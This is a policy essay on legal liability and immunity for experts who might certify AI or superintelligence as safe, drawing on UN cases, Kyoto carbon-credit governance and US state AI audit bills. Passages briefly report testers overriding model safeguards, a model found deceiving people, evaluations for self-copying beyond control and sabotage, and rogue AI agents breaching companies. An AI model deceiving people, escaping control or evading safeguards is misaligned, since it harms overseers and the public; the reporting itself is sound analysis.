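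Nearly all states accept these rules, which also cover inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those inspectors check what states do with nuclear material, so the UN system already gives immunity to people whose work resembles certification.

### Mazilu and the right to work at home

Governments have resisted section 22 mainly when the expert was one of their own citizens. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report on human rights and young people for a UN sub-commission, but he did not appear at the sessions where he was due to present it. Romania said he was ill, while Mazilu told the UN in messages that the authorities would not let him travel.

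In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether section 22 applied to Mazilu, according to the court's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention*. Romania argued that someone who wrote an occasional report was not an expert on a mission, and that any protection began only when he set out on a journey. On 15 December 1989 the judges unanimously disagreed, holding that Mazilu was an expert on a mission even while he worked at home between sessions, and that his health had not changed this.

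The ruling matters to anyone who might join an international panel, because most members would work from home for a few weeks a year and would face the greatest legal risk from prosecutors in their own country. Italy and South Korea both tried their own citizens, over the L'Aquila and Pohang earthquakes respectively. But the court had been asked only whether the treaty applied, and its answer could not by itself secure a travel permit.

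### Cumaraswamy's interview

The second case involved Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist who became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. A special rapporteur is an outside expert who investigates a human rights issue for the UN. In November 1995 the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* quoted Cumaraswamy in an article, and several plaintiffs sued him in Malaysia for defamation. They sought US$112 million in total, according to the court's press communiqué, *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999).

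Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, found that Cumaraswamy had been speaking in his official capacity. The UN's legal counsel had already asked Malaysia, in January 1997, to tell its courts promptly that he was immune, according to a note by the United Nations (1998). The government should have passed on the Secretary-General's finding but did not, and the suits continued.

In April 1999 the International Court of Justice decided by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held that the Secretary-General has the primary authority to judge whether an expert acted within his mission, and that national courts must give his finding "the greatest weight". It also held that national courts must settle immunity at the start of a case. All the judges agreed that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any costs the Malaysian courts imposed on him.

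Under this ruling, section 22 can cover an interview as well as a formal report. It does not require the expert to be right or even careful, so a UN expert who gave an interview about his official work as careless as De Bernardinis's in L'Aquila would probably be immune unless the Secretary-General waived the immunity.

The immunity was slow to take effect. By the time of the opinion, Cumaraswamy had been dealing with the consequences of one article for more than three years. The 1946 treaty made the opinion binding on Malaysia, and the government promised to respect it, but a later UN resolution, *Applicability of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities*, still called for "further efforts" from the government. Cumaraswamy told the Malaysian news site Malaysiakini that a case brought by two companies had been approaching a hearing before the plaintiffs decided to withdraw (*Last of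 defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*).

Cumaraswamy was still better off than the others the plaintiffs sued over the same article. A lawyer and a law firm settled out of court, and a journalist was still a defendant when Cumaraswamy's last case was ending.

### The board that approved carbon credits

Many experts whose work looks like a UN mission have no such protection. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a project such as a wind farm could earn credits for the emissions it avoided, which companies could sell. Private auditors checked each project, and an executive board then decided whether to register it and issue the credits. The board was in effect certifying that the cuts were real.

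The board's members served without pay and in a personal capacity. The board had no legal personality, so a company that wanted damages would have to sue the members instead. In 2005 the members told the treaty's governments that they were worried about this.

UNFCCC staff found that the board's members had immunity in Germany, where the secretariat is based, and at meetings in other countries that had agreed to it. The governments had tried to extend the German immunity by declaring that the board's electronic votes would count as taken in Germany, but a judge in another country was free to ignore this declaration.

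The 2005 note also ranks experts by risk, with advisers facing little and decision-makers facing more. The higher-risk group includes experts whose technical recommendations lead to decisions because the officials in charge have to rely on them. Certifiers belong in this group even if a government formally makes the final decision.

Most of the claims the board expected would have come from refusals. A developer might sue over a rejected project, or an auditor over the loss of its accreditation. The board could also review an auditor's request for credits on grounds of "fraud, malfeasance or incompetence", and an innocent auditor might sue for libel. English courts would probably have rejected most claims for lost profits, but the board's members could have faced lawsuits in any country, under rules they did not know.

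### Why UN immunity did not reach the board

The climate secretariat asked the UN's lawyers whether section 22 could cover these experts. In a June 2006 memo, published in UNFCCC's *Consultations entre le secrétariat et le Secrétaire général* (2006), the lawyers answered that it could not. The Secretary-General had not appointed the experts and they were not on a mission for the UN, because the bodies created by the Kyoto Protocol were not UN organs. A General Assembly vote would not have been enough to include them, since states would also have had to amend the 1946 treaty and their own laws.

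The lawyers suggested four other routes. The governments could amend the Kyoto Protocol, write a separate treaty on immunity, decide to apply the 1946 rules by analogy, or let the secretariat negotiate with each country in turn. All four depended on action by individual countries.

Meanwhile the secretariat commissioned a risk analysis firm to find out what insurance would cost. The firm's study, UNFCCC's *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2008), covered about 170 members of the Kyoto bodies and their panels and roughly 200 reviewers. It estimated that a single American lawsuit lasting five years could cost US$165,000 in legal fees and expenses, even before any damages. Its estimates of the premiums were:

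| Maximum cover | Damages and legal costs | Legal costs only |
|---|---|---|
| €2.5 million | €122,500 | €82,000 |
| €5 million | €197,000 | €130,500 |
| €10 million | €325,000 | €221,000 |

At these prices, the policyholder pays the first €50,000 of a claim under the full policy, or the first €25,000 under the cheaper one. Even the most expensive policy would have cost less than €900 per person covered. But €10 million is small compared with a market worth more than €5 billion in 2006. The professional policy also excluded criminal acts and fines, whereas Section 22 covers prosecutions and has no financial limit.

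The firm also considered an indemnity, under which the Kyoto bodies would pay any damages awarded against a member. It strongly advised keeping the indemnity secret, because companies would be more likely to sue if they knew that somebody could pay. A company seeking millions of euros has little reason to sue an unpaid scientist, but this would not discourage a company that wanted to frighten a board member.

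No one had sued any of the experts by 15 May 2008. The board had received twelve letters of complaint or concern in less than a year. Some senders alleged losses of several million euros, and in two cases the companies reserved the right to go to court. The firm thought these letters proved that the danger was "growing larger by the day" and that lawsuits were only a matter of time. Twelve letters are weak evidence for that forecast, given that about 7,000 organisations were taking part in the Kyoto schemes.

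The fear of lawsuits did not stop the scheme either. Developers had submitted 3,344 projects for checking by February 2008, and the board kept registering projects and issuing credits while its members asked for immunity. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to recruit certifiers, but the board's mistakes would mostly have cost people money. Volunteers might have been harder to find if an error could have led to a manslaughter charge.

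Governments were slow to fix the problem. Australia proposed in 2009 that the Kyoto experts should have immunity from lawsuits, according to IISD (2009), which reports on environmental negotiations. A year later, the draft text in UNFCCC (2010) still had square brackets around the word "privileges" and the name of the treaty it was meant to serve, a sign that negotiators had not agreed on either. When Glasgow hosted the UN climate conference in 2021, Scotland gave the board's representatives immunity for their meeting there, under an order headed *Immunity from suit and legal process for representatives of the Executive Board*. The board had raised the problem sixteen years earlier, and its members were apparently still getting immunity separately for each meeting.

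### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. Under its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's job is to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. It may not deal with military AI.

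The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, as IISD reported in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

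The panel issued a preliminary report in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it that month in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the report presents a broad consensus while noting that "no member endorses every point", and does not explain who disagreed about what. They also wanted the panel to publish each member's interests, and noted that it had named its funders (three governments and a private foundation) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of having one.

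For a scientific review, the first complaint is fair. But a phrase like "no member endorses every point" does protect the members. The L'Aquila appeal court held that each expert was responsible only for his own statements, and a claimant would struggle to attribute any sentence in the panel's report to a particular person. A certificate could not protect experts in the same way, because a government would want to know who vouched for it.

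### Whether the panel's members have immunity

Neither the founding resolution nor the call for candidates mentions immunity, but the panel's members probably have it. The General Assembly established the panel "within the United Nations" and gave it a task, whereas the Kyoto bodies belonged to a separate treaty. The Secretary-General recommended the members but did not appoint them. That should not matter much, since he did not appoint Cumaraswamy either; the Commission on Human Rights did.

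The panel's independence from the UN probably does not prevent its members from being protected as experts on mission. Special rapporteurs also reach their own conclusions, and the court readily protected them. But someone could still object that the two roles sound inconsistent. At the panel's first meeting, the Secretary-General told members that they would provide assessments independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations", while experts on mission normally sign a declaration that they will act solely in the UN's interests and take no instructions from outside. It would be sensible for the UN to confirm the members' status in writing before anyone sues them.

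Even with clear status, members would have to be careful about the capacity in which they spoke. Bengio co-chairs the panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. If he told a newspaper that a company's new model was dangerous and the company sued him, the Secretary-General would have to decide whether he had spoken for the panel. In Cumaraswamy's case, it helped that the article repeatedly described him as special rapporteur.

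### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and then commissioned it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

Bengio has the final say over who joins the writing group. Experts from a range of countries comment on drafts through an advisory panel, which the secretariat sets up with their governments. Under the procedures published in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the chair and secretariat are to work towards consensus when people disagree. The first full edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it.

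The contributors are working on a project that a national government commissioned, so section 22 would not cover them. If someone sued them in England, they would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence, which should be enough to protect them for now. They summarise research for a worldwide audience, so their relationship to any one victim is even more distant than that of the British geologists to the villagers of Bangladesh. The disclaimer also makes it harder to argue that anyone was entitled to treat the report as a guarantee.

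### What would have to change

Neither body has been asked to certify an AI system, and neither could do so under its present terms. The UN says in its *FAQ* that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The British-backed report reviews evidence and does not declare any system safe.

To turn the UN panel into a certifier, the General Assembly would first have to give it a new mandate and a standard to apply. It would probably also have to lift the ban on military subjects, since armies would clearly be interested in a superintelligence built by a civilian company. The Assembly could make these changes in 2027, when it may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a wider review of digital cooperation.

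The panel would then need access to the system. At present it synthesises existing research. Tucker and colleagues note that its preliminary report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, while warning that developers assess their own safety. France's medicines agency depended on Servier in a similar way. If the panel had no power to run its own tests, it would largely be certifying what the developer had told it.

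The panel would also need a rule for reaching a verdict. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the founding resolution gives no guidance on procedure, so the members have had to write their own. Forty people can publish a review that none of them fully endorses, but before ruling on whether a technology is safe, they would have to decide how many votes were needed to declare it safe and whether dissenters could record their opposition by name.

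Finally, the certificate would need legal force. A General Assembly resolution could not by itself forbid a company to switch on a superintelligence, so states would need national laws or a treaty that made permission conditional on the certificate. If they created a new body under a treaty, they could easily repeat the Kyoto mistake and leave its experts outside section 22. The Law of the Sea Convention avoided this by including immunity for its tribunal's judges in the treaty itself. A later amendment would protect certifiers only in the countries that had ratified it.

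## What AI testing bodies certify and what they decline to certify

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review evidence that others have gathered. Several organisations test AI systems themselves, sometimes before release, but none of the leading ones certifies an advanced model as safe. Legislators in California and Ohio proposed that private certifiers do this, and that developers who obtained a certificate receive protection from lawsuits. California removed that protection before its bill became law in September 2026.

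### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the evaluations measure capabilities that may pose risks. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute meant the results as early warnings of possible harm, not as stamps for a "safe" or "unsafe" system, and that it called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight", not a regulator. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also describes the results as a snapshot that did not designate systems safe or unsafe "in any formal capacity".

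This caution has a good scientific basis. A test can show that a model will help with a cyberattack, but a model that refuses may still help when the request is reworded. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its testers could override the safeguards on all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

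According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Anyone certifying such a model would have to say how many hours were enough, much as the engineers at Brumadinho had to judge what safety factor was enough.

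The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the tests are. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models while objecting that the British and American testers use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

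The institute's wording also leaves it with little legal exposure. Like the British geologists in Bangladesh, it can say that it never certified anything as safe. Developers can release a model without its approval, so it also lacks the control that the inspector of Perrett's aircraft had. The weakness of the tests would be reason enough for the wording, so none of this shows that fear of lawsuits explains it.

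The American equivalent is a small division of the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The division evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the division signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests and research related to national security.

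The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies. It covers models' hacking capabilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model could do well on such tests and still be dangerous in other ways, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

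By November the division had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

If the centre ever had to certify a model, the Westfall Act would normally protect its staff from personal claims for negligence, so lawsuits would probably not be their main worry. They might worry more about displeasing the White House, much as TÜV SÜD Brasil's engineers worried about losing Vale's business.

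### Private evaluators

Developers also let private organisations test their models. METR, an American nonprofit, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. That conclusion comes closer to certifying safety than the British institute's results do, but it covers only those dangers and relies partly on assurances from OpenAI. METR said at the time that it took no payment from developers for evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits.

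Evaluators can also advise against a release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, in which it said it had largely corrected the problem Apollo had found. Apollo had no power to stop the release, unlike an inspector whose signature is required.

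Contracts between developers and private evaluators are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has promised to pay an evaluator's legal costs, or whether an evaluator has capped what it would owe the developer for a mistake. Such a cap would not normally bind an injured member of the public, who never agreed to it.

### Europe's insured certifiers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires private firms called notified bodies to assess and certify some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, before they go on sale. Under Article 31, a notified body must have appropriate liability insurance unless its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. A victim or client with a valid claim should therefore be able to collect damages, at least up to the limit of the policy. But firms are shut out of the work if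 they cannot buy insurance, as British surveyors found after the Grenfell Tower fire.

Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those models with advice from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk at European level. It has no power to clear a model for release, so its members could be criticized for missing a danger or raising a false alarm, but not for signing a certificate that wrongly declares a model safe.

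### How California dropped its safe harbour

California's Senate Bill 813 originally went much further. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. This kind of rule, which shields anyone who meets stated conditions from liability, is called a safe harbour.

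The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts its cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty for the certifier was the loss of its official designation.

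The analysis describes the defence as covering "any party". If that reading was right, a certifier sued by a victim might even have been able to use its own mistaken certificate as a defence.

Users of a certified model would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make any harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for business would have been tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified.

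Supporters of the bill, including academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing claims, replied that courts could already take such standards into account. A company could cite its compliance with a good standard as evidence that it had been careful, but victims should not lose their rights because of a poor one. This is a strong reply because developers could benefit from good standards without a safe harbour. However, they would have less certainty, since they would learn whether a standard was good enough only after a lawsuit.

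The bill's author soon agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. A later version dropped the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Legislators also reduced what a verifier would have to find. Under the bill as it stood in June 2026, a specially designated verifier was still expected to be able to establish that a system "has achieved and will maintain a level of risk that is appropriate", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law contains no such requirement. It defines an AI audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A verifier must have expertise in assessing risk but does not have to declare any model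 safe.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and a companion bill, Assembly Bill 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The alliance objected, among other things, that Senate Bill 813 did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent.

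The system is voluntary and will take years to start. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. A state agency then has until January 2028 to decide how to select verifiers.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, but it would not have solved the problem at Brumadinho, because a developer can still hire a different verifier next time.

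The companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029 and to give clients a signed and dated statement that they followed its rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors who break those rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for twelve months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The three-year wait that Jean-Michel Alexandre ignored in France was much stricter.

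### Who pays if a verifier is wrong

Under Senate Bill 813, the developer can still be sued. A court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. The bill does not mention claims against the verifier, so ordinary negligence law would apply to them.

California's courts have allowed people to sue private certifiers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), an appeal court held that a woman who slipped in new shoes could sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for carelessly giving them the magazine's seal of approval. A verifier that passes a dangerous AI model would resemble the publisher in some respects, since both make money by vouching for other people's products.

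But the buyer of the shoes said she had relied on the seal, whereas a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would probably never have heard of the verifier. The verifier could also reply that it had checked the developer's internal controls and never said the car was safe. In most cases, a victim would do better to sue the developer, which built the product and usually has more money.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the attorney general license verifiers, and would create a presumption against liability for injuries from a risk the verifier had checked. To overcome it, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had, for example, been reckless, misled the verifier or concealed a newly discovered risk, and that this had caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not one of the listed grounds, so a careless developer would keep its protection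 if it had told the verifier everything it knew and followed the verifier's instructions.

Under the Ohio bill, the attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, unless the public interest called for a chance to put things right first. This would apply even if the verifier had been diligent.

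| Proposal or law | What a certificate or audit does for the developer | What the verifier risks losing |
|---|---|---|
| California, March 2025 | Gives a defence to everything except intentional misconduct | Its designation |
| California, amendments agreed in spring 2025 | Creates a presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Its designation |
| California, as signed in September 2026 | Gives the court evidence to consider | Its designation, and damages under ordinary law |
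| Ohio, as introduced | Creates a presumption that only strong evidence of listed misconduct can overcome | Its licence after a material harm, even without fault |

A verifier in Ohio could thus lose its business after one accident but would not lose its licence for refusing a safe model, which gives it a strong reason to make defensive decisions. But verification would be voluntary, and a verifier that depended on developers' fees could hardly refuse everyone.

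Neither penalty would compensate the victim. The bill does not specify whether a victim could sue the verifier. Its presumption is not expressly limited to developers, so a verifier might try to use it too, although the exceptions suggest that the drafters were thinking of companies that build or use AI.

The bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50, and it does not appear among the laws enacted by 3 August in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Virginia decided to study the idea first, and its General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on a framework for verifiers and, if it recommended one, on whether licensing them was feasible.

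### Compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

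This gives a named person responsibility for a certificate about a leading AI developer. But the auditor certifies only compliance, and a developer could comply with the law and still release a model that caused serious harm. An auditor sued over that harm could fairly say that the report never promised the model was safe. That defense would be weaker if the auditor had missed a breach of the plan that led to the harm.

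A draft federal bill released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require an audit twice a year by a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would also assess whether the developer's safety plan was adequate, which takes more judgment than checking whether the developer followed it. A federal centre could discipline verifiers and refer problems to the attorney general.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a stricter system that month. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's role. But under Anthropic's accompanying framework, evaluators would do less than an inspector who certifies an aircraft for the agency. They would review the developer's own risk report and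 publish any disagreement with its main claims, and someone else would have to decide from that opinion whether to allow the release.

Industry groups in California, including the California Chamber of Commerce, have asked for auditors who would face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence" and ethical violations. They also called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Both points are reasonable, but a profession with few members and no settled standards may struggle to recruit people willing to accept that liability.

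### Who would lift a ban on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have designed a treaty to implement the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

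Under the proposal, inspectors would monitor AI chips and check that permitted training used only approved methods. Like the auditors in Illinois, they would determine whether people were obeying the rules, which is easier than determining whether a superintelligence would be safe.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

1. a strong field of research on AI alignment, meaning the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, with years of success in solving related problems
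2. an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
3. strong controls on the misuse and spread of the technology
4. a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

They call the exact details "open to debate" and add that world leaders may also want to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power first.

The first condition would give a certifier something concrete to examine. But the researchers also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where humanity might not recover from a mistake. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems would be incomplete evidence about a superintelligence. The fourth condition reduces this problem somewhat, because a monitored project could stop if new dangers appeared. It would also require someone to keep judging the risk after the ban ended,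 as the French medicines agency should have done with Mediator.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The researchers want to limit how many parties must agree to changes, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. The two governments would therefore presumably have the main say in lifting the ban. But the conditions do not specify who would determine whether a consensus existed, or how much disagreement it would allow. The researchers think that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so in their view nobody is qualified to certify that such AI is safe today.

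Governments might also abandon the treaty before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position could lift its own ban because of an intelligence report about the rival, without any finding that superintelligence was safe.

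## Whether fear of blame would stop a panel from certifying superintelligence

A government that wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence in an orderly way might appoint a panel to certify that the remaining risk was acceptable. The members would know what happened to the defendants in L'Aquila and Brumadinho. They might conclude that only signing could ruin them, and keep refusing however good the evidence became.

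Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, have long argued that fear of blame makes its staff too cautious. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an advocacy page, points out that the agency's reviewers are immune from lawsuits but still dread congressional hearings and hostile press coverage. Reporters can interview the parents of a child killed by an approved drug, but parents whose child would have been saved by a drug the FDA held back may never find out. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, puts the victims of such delays in an "invisible graveyard".

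Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes him and adds that the United States approved beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, three years after Britain, a delay that may have led to about 30,000 American deaths. The FDA did approve Posicor, a blood pressure drug that caused more than 140 deaths. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) reports that newspapers then singled out individual advisers by how they had voted. The 30,000 figure is rough and comes from a critic, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the deaths from Posicor.

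The contrast could be greater for superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to certify a safe system might leave millions to die of diseases it would have cured, and nobody could identify any of them. Certifiers do sometimes stop signing when their liability grows, as the rating agencies did in 2010 and uninsured surveyors did with the EWS1 form.

### How much risk a frightened expert would accept

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how fear might affect the decision. Suppose an expert cares only about the consequences for herself. If she certifies a technology and it proves safe, she gains a benefit b, perhaps in reputation. If it fails, she pays a cost C in damages, prison or disgrace. If she refuses to certify, she pays a cost r, such as lost fees. When the chance of failure is p, certifying is worth on average:

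(1 − p) × b − p × C

Refusing is worth −r. She does better by certifying if:

p < (b + r) ÷ (b + C)

The right-hand side is the highest risk at which she will sign.

| Benefit of a correct clearance (b) | Cost of refusing (r) | Cost of a false clearance (C) | Highest risk she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 10% |

Fear lowers the limit but never takes it to zero, so even a very frightened expert will sign if she thinks the risk is low enough. Fear changes her decision only when her estimate of the risk lies between her limit with the fear and her limit without it. At a risk of 5 per cent, for example, she refuses if C is 99 and signs if C is 9. At 0.5 per cent she signs in both cases, and at 20 per cent she refuses in both.

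The last row shows another way to get an expert to sign. Raising the penalty for refusing by 9 has the same effect as cutting the penalty for a false clearance by 90, so a government or a developer may find it easier to pressure experts than to protect them.

### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

Researchers have trouble measuring how much fear of lawsuits changes experts' behaviour, because members of a profession usually all work under the same law. The US military's health system is an exception. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over malpractice by military doctors on a base, but their dependents and retired personnel can. Any patient, including one on active duty, can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract to the military.

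*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to estimate how much hospital care is defensive. The study had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the economic research organisation that first issued the study. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated on bases with those treated elsewhere. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, they measured the ordinary difference in care using patients who could sue in both places, and adjusted for it. They also studied the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from places where they could not sue to places where they could.

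Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse, though they did not regard that as settled, and they called their spending estimate "suggestive". In an interview headed *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the two concluded that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on American health spending.

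Doctors who faced lawsuits mostly reacted by ordering more tests, and a panel afraid of blame might similarly ask a developer for another six months of experiments and then sign. Some of those experiments might be useful even if the panel requested them out of fear.

But the study may understate how a panel would react, because a certifier can always decline to sign, while a doctor can hardly refuse to treat a patient. Families treated on a base would also normally have had to sue the government rather than the doctor, so the doctor's own money was rarely at risk. NBER adds that military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, which may affect how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

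### Caution in approving drugs

To show that fear makes regulators too cautious, researchers first have to work out how cautious regulators should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate this for drug trials. The conventional standard gives a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter standard rejects more useless drugs but also more good ones, so the economists weighed the error of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one, using American data on the harm each disease does.

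For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best threshold was 27.9 per cent, so the usual 2.5 per cent was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found the usual threshold too lenient. FEE cites the study in arguing that the FDA is far too conservative, but the prostate result does not fit that argument. Fear of blame should make reviewers too strict about every disease. Applying the same conventional threshold to very different illnesses would explain both results, even if reviewers had no fear of blame.

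A change after a scandal would be better evidence. After the painkiller Vioxx was recalled in 2004, drug companies and industry observers said the FDA had become more reluctant to approve new drugs and new uses for old ones, according to KFF Health News' *Experts Say FDA More Cautious in Approving New Drugs*. The agency denied it. The companies pointed to unexpected delays and rejections, but a company whose product has been rejected has an obvious reason to blame an overcautious regulator.

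The evidence from medicine suggests that fear of blame modestly affects how much checking experts do. It is much weaker evidence that fear stops them from approving things.

### A limit that may be too generous

Even an expert who fears blame may be too willing to certify a technology that could cause a catastrophe, although people who worry about defensive decisions usually assume that fear makes experts refuse too often. With C at 99, the expert in the model accepts any risk below 1 per cent. If failure would kill all eight billion people, a 1 per cent risk would amount to 80 million expected deaths.

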